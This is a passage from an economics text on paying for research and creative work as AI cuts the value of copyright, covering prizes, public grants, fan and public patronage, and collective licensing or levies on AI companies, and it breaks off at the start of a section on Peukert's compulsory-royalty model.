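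AI also changes who finds a prize contest worth entering. The team in the foundation's contest needed a $1.6 million prize because an attempt cost $200,000 and it had a one-in-eight chance of winning. If AI agents beat it to the result half the time, its chance falls to one in sixteen, and it won't enter for less than $3.2 million. If the foundation only wants the software, losing the team may not matter. It should let AI entries compete and offer a smaller prize, since an attempt may now cost far less than $200,000.

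A sponsor who wants people to develop a skill can't rely on that contest. A ban on AI would be hard to enforce when entrants work at home and submit only a finished file. The sponsor could instead pay for what people learn. For the Riemann proof, it could offer a prize for the explanation that helps the most graduate students pass an oral exam on the argument, given by examiners who don't know which explanation each student used. An AI system might well write the winning explanation, but the students would still have learned the mathematics.

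## Funding research with public grants

A grant pays for the research attempt itself, so it can support teams that can't afford to fail and won't enter a prize contest, however large the prize. Before the Second World War the American government did most of the research it paid for in its own laboratories, but by 2003, according to Maurer and Scotchmer, about 70% of its research money went to outsiders. The best-known American funders are the National Institutes of Health (NIH), for medicine, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), for most other sciences.

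A funder has to decide whether to fund projects or people, how long to fund them, who selects the recipients and who owns the results. Each choice depends on what would motivate researchers to do the work once they already have the money.

### Why researchers deliver after being paid

Researchers deliver results mainly because they want the next grant, as Gallini and Scotchmer argued about the NIH. Maurer and Scotchmer model this as a repeated game, in which the same parties keep dealing with each other, and calculate how large a grant must be to make delivering worthwhile.

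Suppose the research costs c, the grant is ρ, the researcher has λ fundable ideas a year, and r is the yearly interest rate. Skipping the work saves c now, but it forfeits the surplus ρ − c on every later grant, which is worth (λ/r)(ρ − c) today. The researcher therefore does the work if

c ≤ (λ/r)(ρ − c), which is the same as ρ ≥ c(1 + r/λ).

If the research costs $100,000 and the interest rate is 5%, a researcher with an idea every two years will do the work for a grant of at least $110,000. One with an idea every twenty years needs at least $200,000, and someone with only one idea will keep the money without doing the work, however large the grant. A modest grant thus keeps researchers with many ideas in the system, even though the funder can't identify them. Curiosity and pride also motivate real scientists, so the true minimums are lower.

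This assumes that the funder supports every good idea. If it supports one in five, the researcher with an idea every two years can expect a grant only every ten years, and the minimum rises to $150,000. If there is also a one-in-ten chance each year that the programme closes, the effect is like raising the interest rate to about 15%, and the minimum becomes $250,000. A funder that rejects most good ideas, or may soon close, therefore has less influence over the researchers it pays.

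### What research money returns

Each NIH institute funds grant applications in order of their reviewers' scores until its money runs out. Whether a field has a few more applications just above or just below the cut-off is close to luck. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used this to compare research areas that got more money than expected with areas that got less. An extra $10 million led to 2.7 more patents by private companies, or about one for every two to three grants. Half of the patents resulting from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for.

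"Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting" estimates that an extra $10 million in funding from the US National Institutes of Health leads to 2.7 more private patents. The estimate covers all private patents in related areas, so the count would not have risen if public money had merely displaced company research. It is imprecise, and anything from about zero to five fits the data. A simpler comparison, which relies less on chance differences in funding, gives 3.2 with a much narrower range. The companies still needed patents to recover the cost of their own work, so this is evidence that grants supply ideas to patent holders, not that grants can do without patents.

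Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied how federal research funding affects productivity across the American economy. They used major changes since World War II in what Congress gave five research agencies, selecting those that probably weren't a reaction to something else that affected productivity. More money for non-military research raised business productivity, but the gain became clear only after 8 to 15 years. In a December 2025 revision, they estimate a return of 140% to 210% and attribute about a fifth of productivity growth since the war to government research.

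The accumulated value of non-military public research has averaged 3.9% of the economy's yearly output, and the study estimates that increasing that value by 1% raises output by about 0.06%. In an economy that produces $100,000 a year, a 1% increase would cost $39 and add about $60 a year to output. This result depends on the study's model of production, and much of the extra money went to NASA, so further spending may well return less. The study found no clear gain from military research, possibly because its benefits take longer to appear or its results stay secret.

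### Small grants to new firms

Governments also give research grants to companies. Under America's Small Business Innovation Research programme, small firms compete for grants from federal agencies. A firm first applies for a Phase 1 grant to test an idea, and the winners can apply for a Phase 2 grant to develop it. According to Cohen et al. (2026), the programme and a smaller sister scheme receive 3.65% of the federal research budget, and the current limits are $305,000 for a Phase 1 grant and $2 million for Phase 2.

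Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, studied grant competitions held between 1995 and 2013, when the grants were smaller. In each competition, officials ranked an average of 11 applicants without knowing where the cut-off would fall, and on average fewer than two won. Firms just above and just below the cut-off were similar beforehand, so later differences between them are probably due to the grant.

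Howell (2017) found in *Financing Innovation* that a Phase 1 grant of $150,000 raised a firm's patents, weighted by later citations, by about 30, or 250% of the average of 12. It also roughly doubled the firm's chance of attracting venture capital. A Phase 2 grant of $1 million doubled an average of 20 citation-weighted patents, a tenth of the Phase 1 gain per dollar. The Phase 2 figure is probably an overestimate, because Howell couldn't use the applicants' rankings for that phase and the winners may have been better firms to start with.

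The effect of a grant on patents shrank by 20% with each grant the firm had already won. This is a problem if funders use the next grant to reward delivery on the last one. The prospect of repeat grants gives experienced recipients a reason to deliver, but those grants also add the least. A funder probably needs both repeat and first-time grants, with part of the budget reserved for people who have never won.

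Who chooses the research topic also matters. The US Air Force used to ask small firms for very specific things, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also let them propose anything they thought it might need. According to NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, winning an open competition made a firm more likely to patent, raise venture capital and have its technology adopted by the military, while winning a conventional competition had no measurable effect on any of these outcomes. The open competitions also drew firms that were newer to defence work.

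Santoleri et al. note that rigorous studies of grants to firms have reported mixed results. Counting only the recipients' own output can understate a scheme's benefits. Some American states add their own money to federal grants, so similar winners in different states receive different sums. Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, used those differences to estimate that for every patent by a recipient of an Energy Department grant, other inventors produce three more. About 60% of that benefit stays in the United States.

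### Projects or people

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He spent almost all of the grant on it anyway, and in 2007 he shared the Nobel Prize for that work. He later wrote that if he had failed to get results in time, his funding would have ended abruptly.

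In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) asked whether a different kind of grant would lead scientists to take more risks in their research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit, funds biologists rather than projects. It appointed most of them for five years, usually renewed them at least once, and gave those it dropped two more years of funding to wind down. A standard National Institutes of Health (NIH) grant lasted three to five years and paid for a project with set deliverables.

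"Incentives and Creativity: Evidence from the Academic Life Sciences" compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointed between 1993 and 1995 with winners of prestigious early-career prizes, giving more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI group. The HHMI scientists published 39% more papers, and 96% more papers that ranked among the 1% most cited. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, and they changed topics more.

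HHMI didn't choose its scientists at random, and it gave them generous budgets and a status that may itself attract citations. Neither explains their extra flops, which are what you would expect from people taking more risks. The design reflects Manso's theory that a funder encourages exploration by tolerating early failure and rewarding later success. Consistent with this, HHMI's first review was lenient and its second was much more sensitive to results.

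Long appointments suit people whose record shows that they have ideas. A small project grant is a cheaper way to test a newcomer, and Howell's results suggest that grant money has the most effect when spent this way.

### Panels or lotteries

In their patent study, Azoulay and colleagues also found that reviewers' rankings of borderline applications didn't predict which would produce more papers or patents. Among 8,704 funded grants within 25 places of the cut-off, ranking 25 places higher went with about 0.2 extra papers, compared with an average of 7.3 per grant. But Li and Agha, who looked at all funded grants, found that better scores did go with better results.

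Reviewers can apparently tell strong proposals from weak ones but can't rank the ones in between. This is the argument for a partial lottery, in which a panel funds the outstanding applications, rejects the poor ones and draws lots for the rest. The Swiss National Science Foundation and New Zealand's Health Research Council have used versions of it. The evidence is indirect, because the study covers only applications that NIH funded, and none were chosen by lottery.

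A lottery could also make applications much shorter. Founders and investors told Howell that applying could take one or two employees two months. If each of 11 applicants assigns one employee, a competition takes 22 months of work. At an assumed $8,000 a month, the applicants together spend $176,000 to compete for about $255,000. A short form would save most of the $176,000.

Awarding grants by lottery weakens researchers' incentive to do the work they were funded for only if those who took their last grant and did nothing can enter again. The funder can preserve that incentive by excluding them.

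### Who owns the result

If a grant covers the whole cost of a work and the recipient keeps exclusive rights, the public pays twice. With AI substitutes on the market, the good book from earlier sections costs $40,000 to write and earns $36,000 under copyright. An author with a full grant and the copyright would receive $76,000, and readers would still lose $18,000 worth of use because of the book's price. A funder who pays the full cost should normally ask for free release, and one who lets the author keep the rights should pay only the shortfall, which is $4,000 here.

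In the United States, the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 allows universities to patent what they discover with federal money, and Maurer and Scotchmer report that most university licensing offices prefer exclusive licences. Federal small-business grants give the government no shares in the firm and ordinarily no right to its inventions. Private ownership makes some sense when someone still has to pay to develop the result, as with a drug that hasn't yet gone through trials.

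Private sponsors usually want more control over research than the government does. When federal funding fell at 22 American universities, according to NBER, researchers' chance of founding a high-tech company nearly halved, and they published less, especially basic research. Their chance of being named on a patent doubled, partly because they moved to funding from companies, which claim the results. Cutting public grants can therefore make research more exclusive, while a replacement for intellectual property is supposed to make it less so.

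Martinez found that privately owned patents with government funding were more strongly correlated with later productivity than purely private ones. Patents that the government both funded and owned had no significant correlation with it on average, although an unusually large share of them were highly disruptive. These are correlations, and the inventions the government keeps may differ in kind from those it leaves to others.

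### When AI can write the proposal and the paper

The prospect of future grants motivates researchers to do the work only if funders can tell whether they did it. Funders usually judge this from the papers, and AI can now write a plausible paper about research that never happened.

If a funder catches a fake with probability q, the condition for doing the work becomes c ≤ q(λ/r)(ρ − c). For example, a project might cost $100,000 (c) and earn a $130,000 grant (ρ), with an interest rate of 5% (r) and a researcher who has an idea every two years (λ = 0.5). Losing future grants would cost this researcher $300,000, so doing the work pays as long as the chance of being caught is above a third. If AI makes fakes good enough to push the chance below that, the grants no longer give this researcher a financial incentive to do the work.

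AI can also make real research cheaper, which strengthens the incentive to do it honestly. If the same project costs $20,000 to do properly, a 2% chance of being caught is enough to deter faking it. The effect varies a lot by field. In mathematics, AI has cut the cost of a real proof and a computer can check it, so faking one is pointless. In archaeology, AI can draft an excavation report but somebody still has to dig, so a fake is much cheaper than the real thing. Funders in fields like that will have to ask for more than the paper, such as raw data, samples or a site visit.

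Proposals have a similar problem. In the example of ten book ideas, a panel that judged correctly 80% of the time approved grants worth about $70,000 more to readers than they cost. If AI makes it easy to submit ten more weak proposals, the panel approves two of them on average. Each costs $32,000 more than it is worth to readers, so the total gain falls to about $6,000. Limits on applications per person can reduce the number of weak proposals. A lottery needs such limits even more, because every extra entry is another chance to win.

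AI also lets good researchers who write badly, or can't spare two months to write a proposal, submit a competent one. But once everyone's proposal is competent, panels learn less from reading them and will probably rely more on applicants' records, which newcomers don't have.

HHMI's renewal process was designed long before AI tools, but it copes with them rather well. Its scientists typically published about 25 papers in their first five years but could submit only five, so producing more papers didn't help. They then had to defend their work in person before a panel of eminent scientists. In-person reviews would be too expensive for every small grant, but a funder could question a random sample of recipients.

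AI is also changing which research gets money. NSF was on course to award about 6,100 new grants in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, 46% below its 2021–24 average and the fewest since the early 1980s, according to *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a summary of a *Nature* report. This was partly because $1 billion of its $8.8 billion budget went into a central account. An NSF employee said most of that money was for a programme of large challenges in areas such as AI and advanced materials.

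The social sciences had received 84 new grants by August, about 11% of the usual number, mostly for AI, cognitive neuroscience and decision-making. Most other social science subjects, including archaeology, had received none. Stone (2026) says in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* that the agency will use AI to accelerate discovery and will get better at measuring what its support achieves. NSF could usefully measure whether AI has cut the cost of research in the fields that lost their grants, though it probably hasn't where fieldwork is the main cost.

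### When the yearly budget fails

Research takes years, but Congress sets agencies' budgets one year at a time. In the last two years, this has disrupted research in several ways, some without changing the total budget.

NIH spent its full budget for outside research in both 2025 and 2026, but the number of its grants fell. It had about 64,000 grants in 2024, just under 58,500 in 2025 and about 56,600 in 2026, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026). The association attributes part of the decline to NIH paying for more projects in full at the start instead of year by year.

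Suppose a funder has $10 million a year and gives five-year grants of $200,000 a year, so it normally supports 50 projects and starts 10 new ones each year. If it begins paying each new grant in full up front, the 40 continuing projects still take $8 million, and the remaining $2 million pays for only two new ones. It can fund four new projects the next year, then six, then eight, and returns to ten in the fifth year. Over the first four years, it funds 20 fewer new projects than it otherwise would have. NSF also paid off the rest of its older grants in lump sums, which leaves even less for new projects in the first year.

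After the change, a project no longer depends on next year's budget, which is an advantage. The drop in total grants also overstates the loss, because NIH counts each yearly renewal as a grant but counts a project paid in advance only once. The number of new and competitively renewed grants is a better measure. It fell 19% in 2025 and recovered in 2026 to 2% below its 2024 level.

People who applied in 2025 were affected most. AAU, an association of research universities, reports that 17% of applicants for NIH research grants succeeded, the lowest rate in 30 years. AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025* reports that the success rate for the standard project grant fell from 27% to 20% for established researchers and from 26% to 19% for those within ten years of their degree. In the repeated game, a fall in the success rate from 27% to 20% raises the smallest grant that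 secures a $100,000 project from about $137,000 to $150,000.

Delays in funding also do damage, because money that arrives in September does little for a laboratory that couldn't pay its staff in March. A government shutdown began on October 1, 2025, and by the end of November NIH had paid out only about 5% of what it normally would have. The administration had proposed cutting NIH's budget by $18 billion. Congress refused and gave it about $49 billion, but by early March 2026 NIH had made only 1,189 new and renewed competitive grants, about half as many as a year earlier, according to Fierce Biotech's *Despite boosted funding, NIH still slow to award grants*.

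Legislators can't easily protect particular fields. NSF's research account was the same in 2024 and 2026, but Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculates that its six traditional research divisions lost $860 million, or 16%. Congress had said that none should lose more than 5%, but all six did. Quinn (2026), in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*, reports that NSF was still more than a billion dollars behind on grants nine days before the fiscal year ended, and describes mass cancellations of existing grants.

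Cancelling grants does the most harm to researchers' incentive to deliver, because those who lose a grant despite doing everything right learn that the next one doesn't depend on their work.

### Work that grants miss

Grant panels find it hardest to judge applicants with no track record. The evidence on small firms shows that funders can reach newcomers with small first grants and open topics, but applicants still have to know that the scheme exists and qualify for it. Creators can use exclusive rights without meeting these conditions, which is why Maurer and Scotchmer value exclusivity for ideas that only one person has had.

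Public grants are a bad fit for popular culture. Other scientists can judge a research proposal because they will use the result, but nobody can judge a pop song from a proposal, and writing the song may take less time than applying. Arts councils do give grants for culture, but their panels have to decide before there is an audience, so what they fund reflects the panels' taste. If a panel turns down a comic novel and the author gives up, nobody will know how many people would have bought it.

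## Paying creators through patronage

The patron can be a fan who spends her own money, a citizen who directs a little public money, or a public body that chooses on everyone's behalf. Patronage doesn't have to rely on a panel, as arts grants usually do.

### When fans pay

Fans pay creators either by subscription, usually monthly, or through crowdfunding, in which a creator sets a funding target and a deadline and backers make pledges. On Kickstarter, the best-known crowdfunding site, backers pay only if the pledges reach the target, so they lose no money if too few others want the project.

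Patreon, a subscription site for podcasters, artists and video makers, pays creators more than $2 billion a year from over 25 million paid memberships, according to Axios' *Patreon crosses $10 billion creator payment milestone* (2025). Substack newsletters have about 5 million paid subscriptions, which the research firm Sacra estimates are worth $450 million a year. Kickstarter backers pledged $706 million to 35,512 projects in 2024 (Tubefilter, 2025).

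Most creators earn very little from patronage. *"Rich-Get-Richer"?* (Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato, 2025) analyzes Patreon earnings records from March 2018, 2021 and 2024. Many creators, especially bigger ones, hide their earnings, so the researchers estimated the missing figures, mainly from subscriber counts. Among creators who made more than $10 a month, the median was $46 to $72 a month, depending on which social network the creator used, and the average was $149 to $373. Above a very low threshold, earnings roughly follow a power law with an exponent of 2, so if 1,000 creators earn more than $100 a month, about 100 earn more than $1,000 and about 10 earn more than $10,000. Earnings became more concentrated between 2018 and 2024 among creators who relied on YouTube, Instagram, Twitch or Facebook.

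Among the top earners, the podcaster Joe Budden takes in about $1 million a month on Patreon, according to Tubefilter (2026). Substack's chief executive said in June 2025 that more than 50 people were earning over $1 million a year there (Kalau, 2026). By Sacra's estimate, those 50 take at least a ninth of the money on Substack.

A creator can estimate in advance whether subscriptions could support her. Suppose she needs $40,000 a year and charges $5 a month, and the site keeps a tenth. Each subscriber brings her $54 a year, so she needs about 740 of them. Nieman Lab (2021) reported that 5 to 10% of Substack's readers paid. At 5%, she needs about 15,000 regular readers. But well under 1% of free subscribers to the median newsletter on beehiiv, a rival service, become paying subscribers (Kalau, 2026). At half a percent, she needs about 150,000.

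Creators also have to keep replacing subscribers who leave. *Quantifying the Creator Economy* (El Sanyoura and Anderson, 2022) analysed every Patreon pledge from 2013 to 2020 and found that a pledge was 33.5 percentage points less likely to last a year than to last a month. A creator with 740 subscribers might therefore need around 250 new ones a year to keep that number.

Stars don't seem to take patronage money from smaller creators. El Sanyoura and Anderson found little sign that patrons have a fixed budget, since people who added a pledge usually spent more in total. But the patrons of the highest earners were also the least likely to support anyone else, so a celebrity who joins a site brings little money to the other creators there.

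Much of what fans pay for is closer to an ordinary purchase than a gift. Patreon members often get bonus episodes, and Substack writers put posts behind a paywall. On Kickstarter, technology projects took about half of the money that successful campaigns raised in the first quarter of 2026, while film, comics and publishing together took about 11%, according to figures in the *Q1 2026 Crowdfunding Report* (2026) by TCF, a marketing agency. The report also put the average successful campaign at $64,567 and the median at $7,060. Kickstarter's biggest campaign ever raised $46.7 million for a printer made by Anker, a Chinese company worth billions, according to Kavin's *Kickstarter Was in Decline. Then It Had Its Biggest Year Ever* (2026).

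A paywall excludes some readers, just as a copyright price does. To avoid that, a creator can ask fans to fund a work that everyone will then get for free. With AI substitutes on the market, the good book from earlier sections is worth $72,000 to its 12,000 readers and costs $40,000 to write, so $3.33 from each reader would pay for it. But each reader gets the book whether or not she contributes, and many will leave the funding to others. Public money can make up for the missing contributions.

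### When citizens direct public money

The economist Dean Baker, writing for the American think tank CEPR, proposes giving each person a tax credit of $100 to $200 to spend only on creative work. Creators would register much as charities do now, by stating what they do, such as writing music. Officials would check for fraud but not for quality. People who didn't want to choose an artist could give their credit to an organisation that supports, say, mystery writers. If 250 million American adults each used a $100 credit, creators would receive $25 billion a year, more than ten times what Patreon pays out.

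Under Baker's proposal, creators who took the patronage money would have no copyright on work they made while registered or for perhaps five years afterwards. Baker argues that the public shouldn't pay for the same work twice, and that the waiting period would stop creators from building a reputation while funded by credits and then profiting from copyright. The rule would need almost no policing, because a defendant in a copyright suit would only have to show that the creator had been registered. AI companies could train on all of these works without owing anything.

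The rule should also limit how much patronage goes to celebrities. Stars have the most to lose by giving up copyright, so many would stay out, as the owners of valuable inventions do in Shavell and van Ypersele's model of optional rewards. This limit weakens as AI makes copyright worth less, because stars then give up less by joining.

To deter people from simply swapping credits, Baker would pay only creators who attract at least $3,000. Thirty friends with $100 each could then qualify only one of the group, who would have to secretly return the others' money. The minimum is less effective against a stranger who offers people $50 in cash for each $100 credit. If 1,000 people accept, he makes $50,000, even if his songs are worthless.

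Credits also spread influence more evenly than the tax deduction for charitable gifts, through which the American government already supports most orchestras and operas. A donor who pays 35% tax on her last dollar of income gets back $35 of a $100 gift, while one who pays 10% gets back at most $10. A flat credit lets both direct the same amount of public money.

In quadratic matching, people give their own money and a sponsor adds to it. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, set the total for each project at the square of the sum of the square roots of the gifts:

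total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

One hundred gifts of $1 produce a total of (100 × 1)² = $10,000, while one gift of $100 produces (10)² = $100. The sponsor pays the difference between this total and the gifts themselves. The sponsor's pool is usually too small to cover every match in full, so the sponsor scales them all down by the same proportion. Here is how a pool of $4,100 would be divided among three projects that have each raised $100.

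| Project | Gifts | Total under the formula | Full match | Match after scaling to a third | Project receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song cycle | 100 of $1 | $10,000 | $9,900 | $3,300 | $3,400 |
| Play | 25 of $4 | $2,500 | $2,400 | $800 | $900 |
| Sculpture | 1 of $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 | $100 |

The squares and roots solve the free-rider problem. With the full match, if one of the song cycle's hundred donors gave slightly more, the project would gain about 100 times the extra amount. Each donor therefore keeps giving until another dollar of funding is worth only one cent to her. Another dollar is then worth one dollar to all hundred donors together, which is the point at which funding should stop.

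Scaling down matches to fit a limited pool weakens a donor's incentive to give. If matches are cut to a third, an extra dollar that would have added $100 to a project adds only about $34, so she gives less than the efficient amount. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) examines how much a limited pool reduces efficiency.

The main danger is fake donors. If the sculptor's one patron splits his $100 among a hundred invented people, the sculpture qualifies for the same match as the song cycle. Because they share a fixed pool, each of those two works then gets about $1,830, and the play's match falls from $800 to about $440. Buterin and colleagues offer variants that limit the cost and give some protection against collusion, but any version needs a reliable way to confirm that each donor is a real, separate person.

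The formula also favours famous creators far more strongly than ordinary giving does. Suppose 10,000 fans give $1 each to a pop star, while 100 poets have 100 fans each who also give $1. Each group of fans gives $10,000 in total, but the star qualifies for about $100 million and the poets for about $1 million between them, so the star takes 99% of the matching pool. In theory this is correct if her songs are worth that much more to the public, but many of the poets' potential fans have never heard of them. A sponsor can cap the match for each project and match only works that anyone can use for free, a rule that would exclude most stars.

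### When a public body chooses

Arts councils give public money to artists and theatres, usually on the advice of panels of people from the field. To compare expert judgment with that of crowds, Mollick and Nanda (2015), in *Wisdom or Madness?*, asked national experts to assess theatre projects that had sought money on Kickstarter (120 projects, according to Knowledge at Wharton). The experts and the crowd mostly agreed. Where they disagreed, the crowd had usually funded a project that the experts would have rejected, and those projects turned out about as well as the ones both groups liked.

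This suggests that a panel adds little when a project already has an audience that will pay. The evidence is weaker for work that only experts want, because a play that misses its Kickstarter target often never opens, so nobody can tell how it would have done. A panel is most useful for that kind of work, so an arts council could leave popular projects to the crowd and spend its time on work whose potential backers are few or have little money.

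Norway leaves its panel much less to decide. Since the 1960s its arts council has bought at least several hundred copies of most new Norwegian fiction titles and sent them to public libraries. The council pays only for published books, and a committee can refuse weak ones. If an author got $4 for each of 1,000 copies, the $4,000 would exactly cover the gap between the good book's cost and its sales. The scheme suits a small language, where even a very good novel may have too few buyers. It would become expensive if publishers used AI to produce hundreds of passable novels, because the committee would have to read them all.

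Public grants expose artists to politics. In May 2025 the National Endowment for the Arts, the US federal arts funder, withdrew many grants it had awarded, saying they didn't fit the President's priorities. An arts council can reduce this risk by paying grants up front and giving panel members fixed terms that a minister can't cut short. Class bias is harder to remove. Panels tend to recruit from established institutions, and opera and theatre audiences are richer than average, so subsidies for these arts can transfer money from poorer taxpayers to wealthier ticket buyers. Buying books for libraries avoids some of this bias, since anyone can borrow them.

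### Composers and their patrons

European composers once depended on courts and churches, but in the 18th century some began to earn part of their living from the market. Joseph Haydn's 1761 contract with the Esterházy family, Hungarian nobles, barred him from giving his new music to anyone else. A new contract in 1779 dropped that condition. Haydn then sold his work to publishers across Europe, and in the 1790s he earned large sums from concerts in London. Mozart left the service of the Archbishop of Salzburg in 1781 to work independently in Vienna. He did well for several years from concerts, lessons and commissions, but by 1788 he was asking a friend for loans.

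Beethoven combined patronage with sales to publishers. In 1809 three noblemen promised him 4,000 florins a year for as long as he stayed in Vienna, with no duty to write anything in particular. Within a few years a currency collapse had destroyed most of the pension's value, one patron had died and another was in financial trouble, but he still had income from publishers.

These careers are a biased sample, because composers whose employers had bad taste have mostly been forgotten. But they show the difference between a patron who controls the work and one who only covers the creator's living expenses. Haydn's music was originally the private possession of the Esterházys, who had something like an exclusive right to it.

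A creator with one patron can lose their whole income if the patron changes his mind. Some people still prefer this arrangement. Nonprofit Quarterly quotes a critic who thinks the greatest patron ever was Pope Julius II, who hired Michelangelo to paint the Sistine Chapel ceiling, but few patrons can find an artist that good to hire. A columnist with 740 subscribers can annoy twenty of them and still keep most of her income. She can't do the same with most of them, so she may end up writing the same column every week.

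Sponsors could gain the kind of power over creators that patrons once had. In October 2026 Substack announced a test in which a brand pays for a month of full access for a writer's free subscribers, or sponsors a single paid post (Rijo, 2026, *Substack adds three formats that let brands pay to open paywalled posts*). Readers gain free access, but a writer who relies on one brand has a strong reason not to criticise it. Substack has not published prices or results.

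### Does AI weaken patronage less than sales?

If patrons pay because they want a particular person to keep working, AI can't replace what they are paying for, however good its pictures are. Patronage should then survive competition from AI better than sales.

Backers seem to care who made the work. Since 2023, Kickstarter has required creators to disclose their use of AI, and *How to Disclose?* (2026) found that projects that disclosed it did significantly worse than similar projects that didn't. The AI projects may have been weaker in ways the data didn't capture, and any penalty falls only on creators who admit to using AI.

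A hobbyist's count of crowdfunding campaigns for tabletop role-playing games is less reassuring. TTRPG Spider (2026) found that 19 of 75 campaigns used AI in January 2024, and 41 of 89 did in January 2026. The AI campaigns raised about $6,000 each in 2024 and $5,500 in 2026, so their number more than doubled with only a small fall in what each raised. The count covers only one part of the market, for one month a year, but many of these backers evidently didn't mind the use of AI.

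Patreon's payouts grew from about $800 million in 2020 to over $2 billion in 2025, a period that includes the arrival of good image generators and chatbots. The growth may have stopped. Backlinko's total of the earnings that creators make public was $24.14 million in January 2025 and $23.97 million in January 2026. These cover only about a seventh of all payouts, and the biggest earners are the most likely to hide theirs, so the totals reflect small creators better than Patreon as a whole.

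Kickstarter also had its best year in 2025, but gadget sales drove much of that. Kickstarter's *A Year in Review* (2025) reports that publishing projects raised over $45 million, their second-highest total, and that more of them passed $1 million than in any earlier year. The leading campaigns came from authors and series that already had large followings.

In July 2026 Patreon laid off a fifth of its staff. 404 Media's *Patreon Lays Off 20 Percent of Its Workforce* reports that Patreon's chief executive, Jack Conte, told staff the company's strategy rests on the value of human creativity and connection. Conte has an obvious interest in believing this. Patreon lets creators use AI and sell AI-generated work, so a membership doesn't guarantee that a person made what members pay for.

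The greater threat is probably to how patrons find creators. Patreon offers little help with discovery, so most supporters arrive from a social network, a search or a link. AI has already reduced illustrators' bookmarks on Pixiv and websites' clicks from Google, so both have lost people who might later have become paying supporters. This is hardest on new artists, who may never reach their first hundred fans, whereas an artist with 5,000 loyal fans can live with it for years.

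A funder could therefore do the most good by helping newcomers. It could match only the first few hundred gifts each creator receives, and stop once she can live on what her supporters pay.

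## Licensing works collectively or charging AI companies a levy

Fans and arts councils pay creators because they want to, but AI companies mostly pay only for material they can't get any other way. Governments can leave payment to the market, help creators bargain together, or force the companies to pay.

### Five arrangements, from voluntary to compulsory

Suppose a company wants to train a model on 100,000 articles by different writers, and each article is worth $20 to it. Finding each writer and agreeing terms costs $200 in staff time, so the company either takes the articles without asking or does without them. If a collecting society represents all the writers, one negotiation costing $100,000 can license all the articles, which are worth $2 million to the company. Every arrangement in this table except individual deals saves costs this way.

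| Arrangement | Who can refuse | Who sets the rate | What the AI company pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual deal | Either side | The two sides | Named works |
| Voluntary collective licence | The company, or a creator who doesn't join | The society and the company | Members' works |
| Extended collective licence | The company, or a creator who opts out | The society and the company, often under public supervision | Works by members and non-members |
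| Statutory licence | No creator; a company can avoid it only by not using the works | A public authority | Any work it can lawfully reach |
| Levy | Nobody who sells the product | Lawmakers | The product, whatever it learned from |

Individual deals suit owners who can withhold something valuable. Reddit, a discussion site, barred unauthorised crawlers from collecting its pages and then sold access to OpenAI and Google, according to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The publisher HarperCollins reportedly asked its authors to license books for AI training at $5,000 a title, split equally between author and publisher.

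Collecting societies already license works collectively for other uses. British societies represented over 600,000 rightsholders in 2024–25 and paid them more than £2.5 billion. But voluntary licensing only works if AI companies agree to buy licences. Merlin, which represents independent record labels, has signed deals with AI music companies, while GEMA, the German society for composers, offered AI developers a licence that none of them bought, and went to court.

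An extended collective licence also covers creators who never joined the society, which helps when the owner can't be traced. Peukert cites an estimate that about 13% of EU books still in copyright have no traceable owner. Clearing the rights to a work can cost 20 to 50 times as much as digitising it. Nordic countries have used these licences since the 1960s. British law permits them if the society represents enough of its field, but nobody there operates one.

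A statutory licence removes the creator's power to refuse. American law has had one for songs since 1909. Once a songwriter has allowed one recording, anyone else can record the song by paying a fixed rate. That rate stayed at two cents a copy from 1909 through 1977, while prices rose about sixfold. A rate set as a percentage of sales keeps up with inflation, but someone still has to choose the percentage.

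A levy is charged on the AI product, so nobody has to prove which works a model learned from. Lawmakers can also decide where the money goes, and a fund outside copyright law can favour local work. If a country instead creates a right to payment within copyright law, the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, generally requires it to pay foreign authors on the same terms as its own.

### Why many rightsholders want to keep the right to refuse

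Most large rightsholders would choose individual deals. The BPI, which represents British record companies, told the government that direct licensing "is emphatically the best way to create value" and that collective licences earn only a fraction as much. An AI company may pay extra for a catalogue that its rivals can't use, but a statutory licence gives every company the same catalogue.

Creators may also care about more than the price. The artists who withdrew their pictures from DeviantArt and Unsplash were partly reacting to how the sites had treated them. If a law forced such artists to license their work for a set payment, some might keep new work private, and the licence would not bring back the works it was meant to fund. A badly set rate also does more damage under a compulsory licence than in a contract, because it affects a whole industry until someone changes it, not just two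 parties until the contract expires.

These arguments have political support. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted 460 to 71 for *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a resolution that called for voluntary collective licences in each sector and said that AI companies must respect a refusal to license. It opposed letting them buy a global training licence for a flat fee. In Britain both the creative industries and the AI sector told the government not to legislate on licensing. They may agree because rightsholders expect to enforce their rights under current law, while AI companies expect to keep training without a licence.

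However, *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing* (2026), by the European think tank Open Future, points out that rightsholders in Europe could already negotiate together if AI companies wanted licences. The companies have had little reason to want them, because training on public web pages carries little legal risk. The paper adds that deals between large companies leave out individual creators and small publications. Some British technology groups worry that licensing will favour the AI companies rich enough to pay for it.

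Exclusive licensing therefore seems best for film studios, record labels and paywalled newspapers, because they can restrict access to their work and buyers want that particular work. It does little for an illustrator who has to keep a portfolio public to attract clients.

### Peukert's case for a compulsory royalty

The fullest economic argument for a statutory licence is the model in Peukert's 2025 report. Its premise is that AI becomes less useful as the works it learned from age.

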